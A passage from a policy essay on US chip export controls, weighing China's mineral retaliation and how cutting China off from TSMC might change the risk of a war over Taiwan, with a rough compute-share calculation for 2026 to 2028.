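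In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents endorsed extending the agreement their negotiators had reached in Kuala Lumpur just before the 2025 truce. If the extension covers the whole truce, the measures both countries suspended remain on hold. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the latest American chip curbs will test the détente.

China's leverage should weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, much as American leverage weakens when China builds chip factories. These facilities take years to build, so the United States is most exposed to retaliation when its chip controls are most effective.

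### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has not ruled out taking by force. Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues that cutting China off from TSMC makes an attack more likely. In his view, China would have less to lose if a war destroyed TSMC's factories, because its companies already couldn't use them. It would also have more to gain relative to the United States, because American AI companies would lose their main supplier while Chinese ones could still use the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

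A rough calculation gives the size of that relative gain. Suppose TSMC stopped production at the end of 2026 and nobody else outside China could make AI chips. Assume that foreign compute would keep growing 2.5-fold a year without a war. China starts with 3 million H100-equivalents and adds only Huawei's output, which keeps growing by 40% a year.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
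| Compute outside China, TSMC working | 47 million | 118 million | 294 million |
| Compute outside China, TSMC stopped | 47 million | 47 million | 47 million |
| Compute in China | 3 million | 4.2 million | 6 million |
| China's share, TSMC working | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| China's share, TSMC stopped | 6% | 8% | 11% |

By the end of 2028, the rest of the world would have 84% less compute than without the war, but still about eight times as much as China. So destroying TSMC could slow the United States badly without putting China ahead. A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence within a few years might still think that worthwhile. This version of the argument is strongest on short timelines, and it applies to any large American lead, whether or not export controls caused it.

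The calculation overstates how much China would gain. TSMC also has factories in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel could make some AI chips. A war would probably cut SMIC off from the foreign parts and servicing that its machines need, so Huawei's output might fall. China also couldn't simply capture and run TSMC's factories, because they depend on the same foreign suppliers.

China still buys many other chips from Taiwan. Chinese customers provided about 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, or roughly $10 billion. The controls mainly cover AI chips and listed companies such as Huawei, so the phone maker Xiaomi was able to launch a processor made on TSMC's 3 nm process in 2025. Taiwan's MediaTek supplies processors to several large Chinese phone makers. A war would hurt all these companies, though China has less to lose now that TSMC has recently suspended some Chinese orders for advanced chips.

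Motives other than chips probably matter much more to Beijing. It had claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and a decision to attack would depend mainly on Taiwanese politics, the military balance and whether the United States would fight. Sanctions and lost shipping would hurt China far more than losing TSMC's chips. In August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, China held some of its largest military exercises ever around Taiwan despite depending on TSMC. The controls therefore probably change the risk of war only slightly, but a war would be so destructive that even a small increase is a serious drawback.

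China's potential losses from a war over Taiwan will shrink as it learns to make its own chips, with or without American controls. It is unlikely to match TSMC's best processes before the late 2030s, but it could replace many older Taiwanese chips sooner. If the controls speed this up, they would weaken deterrence sooner. That effect would come mostly in the 2030s, much later than retaliation over minerals.

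Thompson's plan to loosen the chip controls would restore some of China's dependence on TSMC, but judging by how it handled the H200, Beijing would probably limit that dependence.

The United States can also reduce its own dependence on Taiwan by building factories elsewhere, so that China would gain less by stopping TSMC. But factories announced now would help little before the early 2030s. The chip-related risk would be greatest if China stopped needing Taiwan's factories before the United States did.
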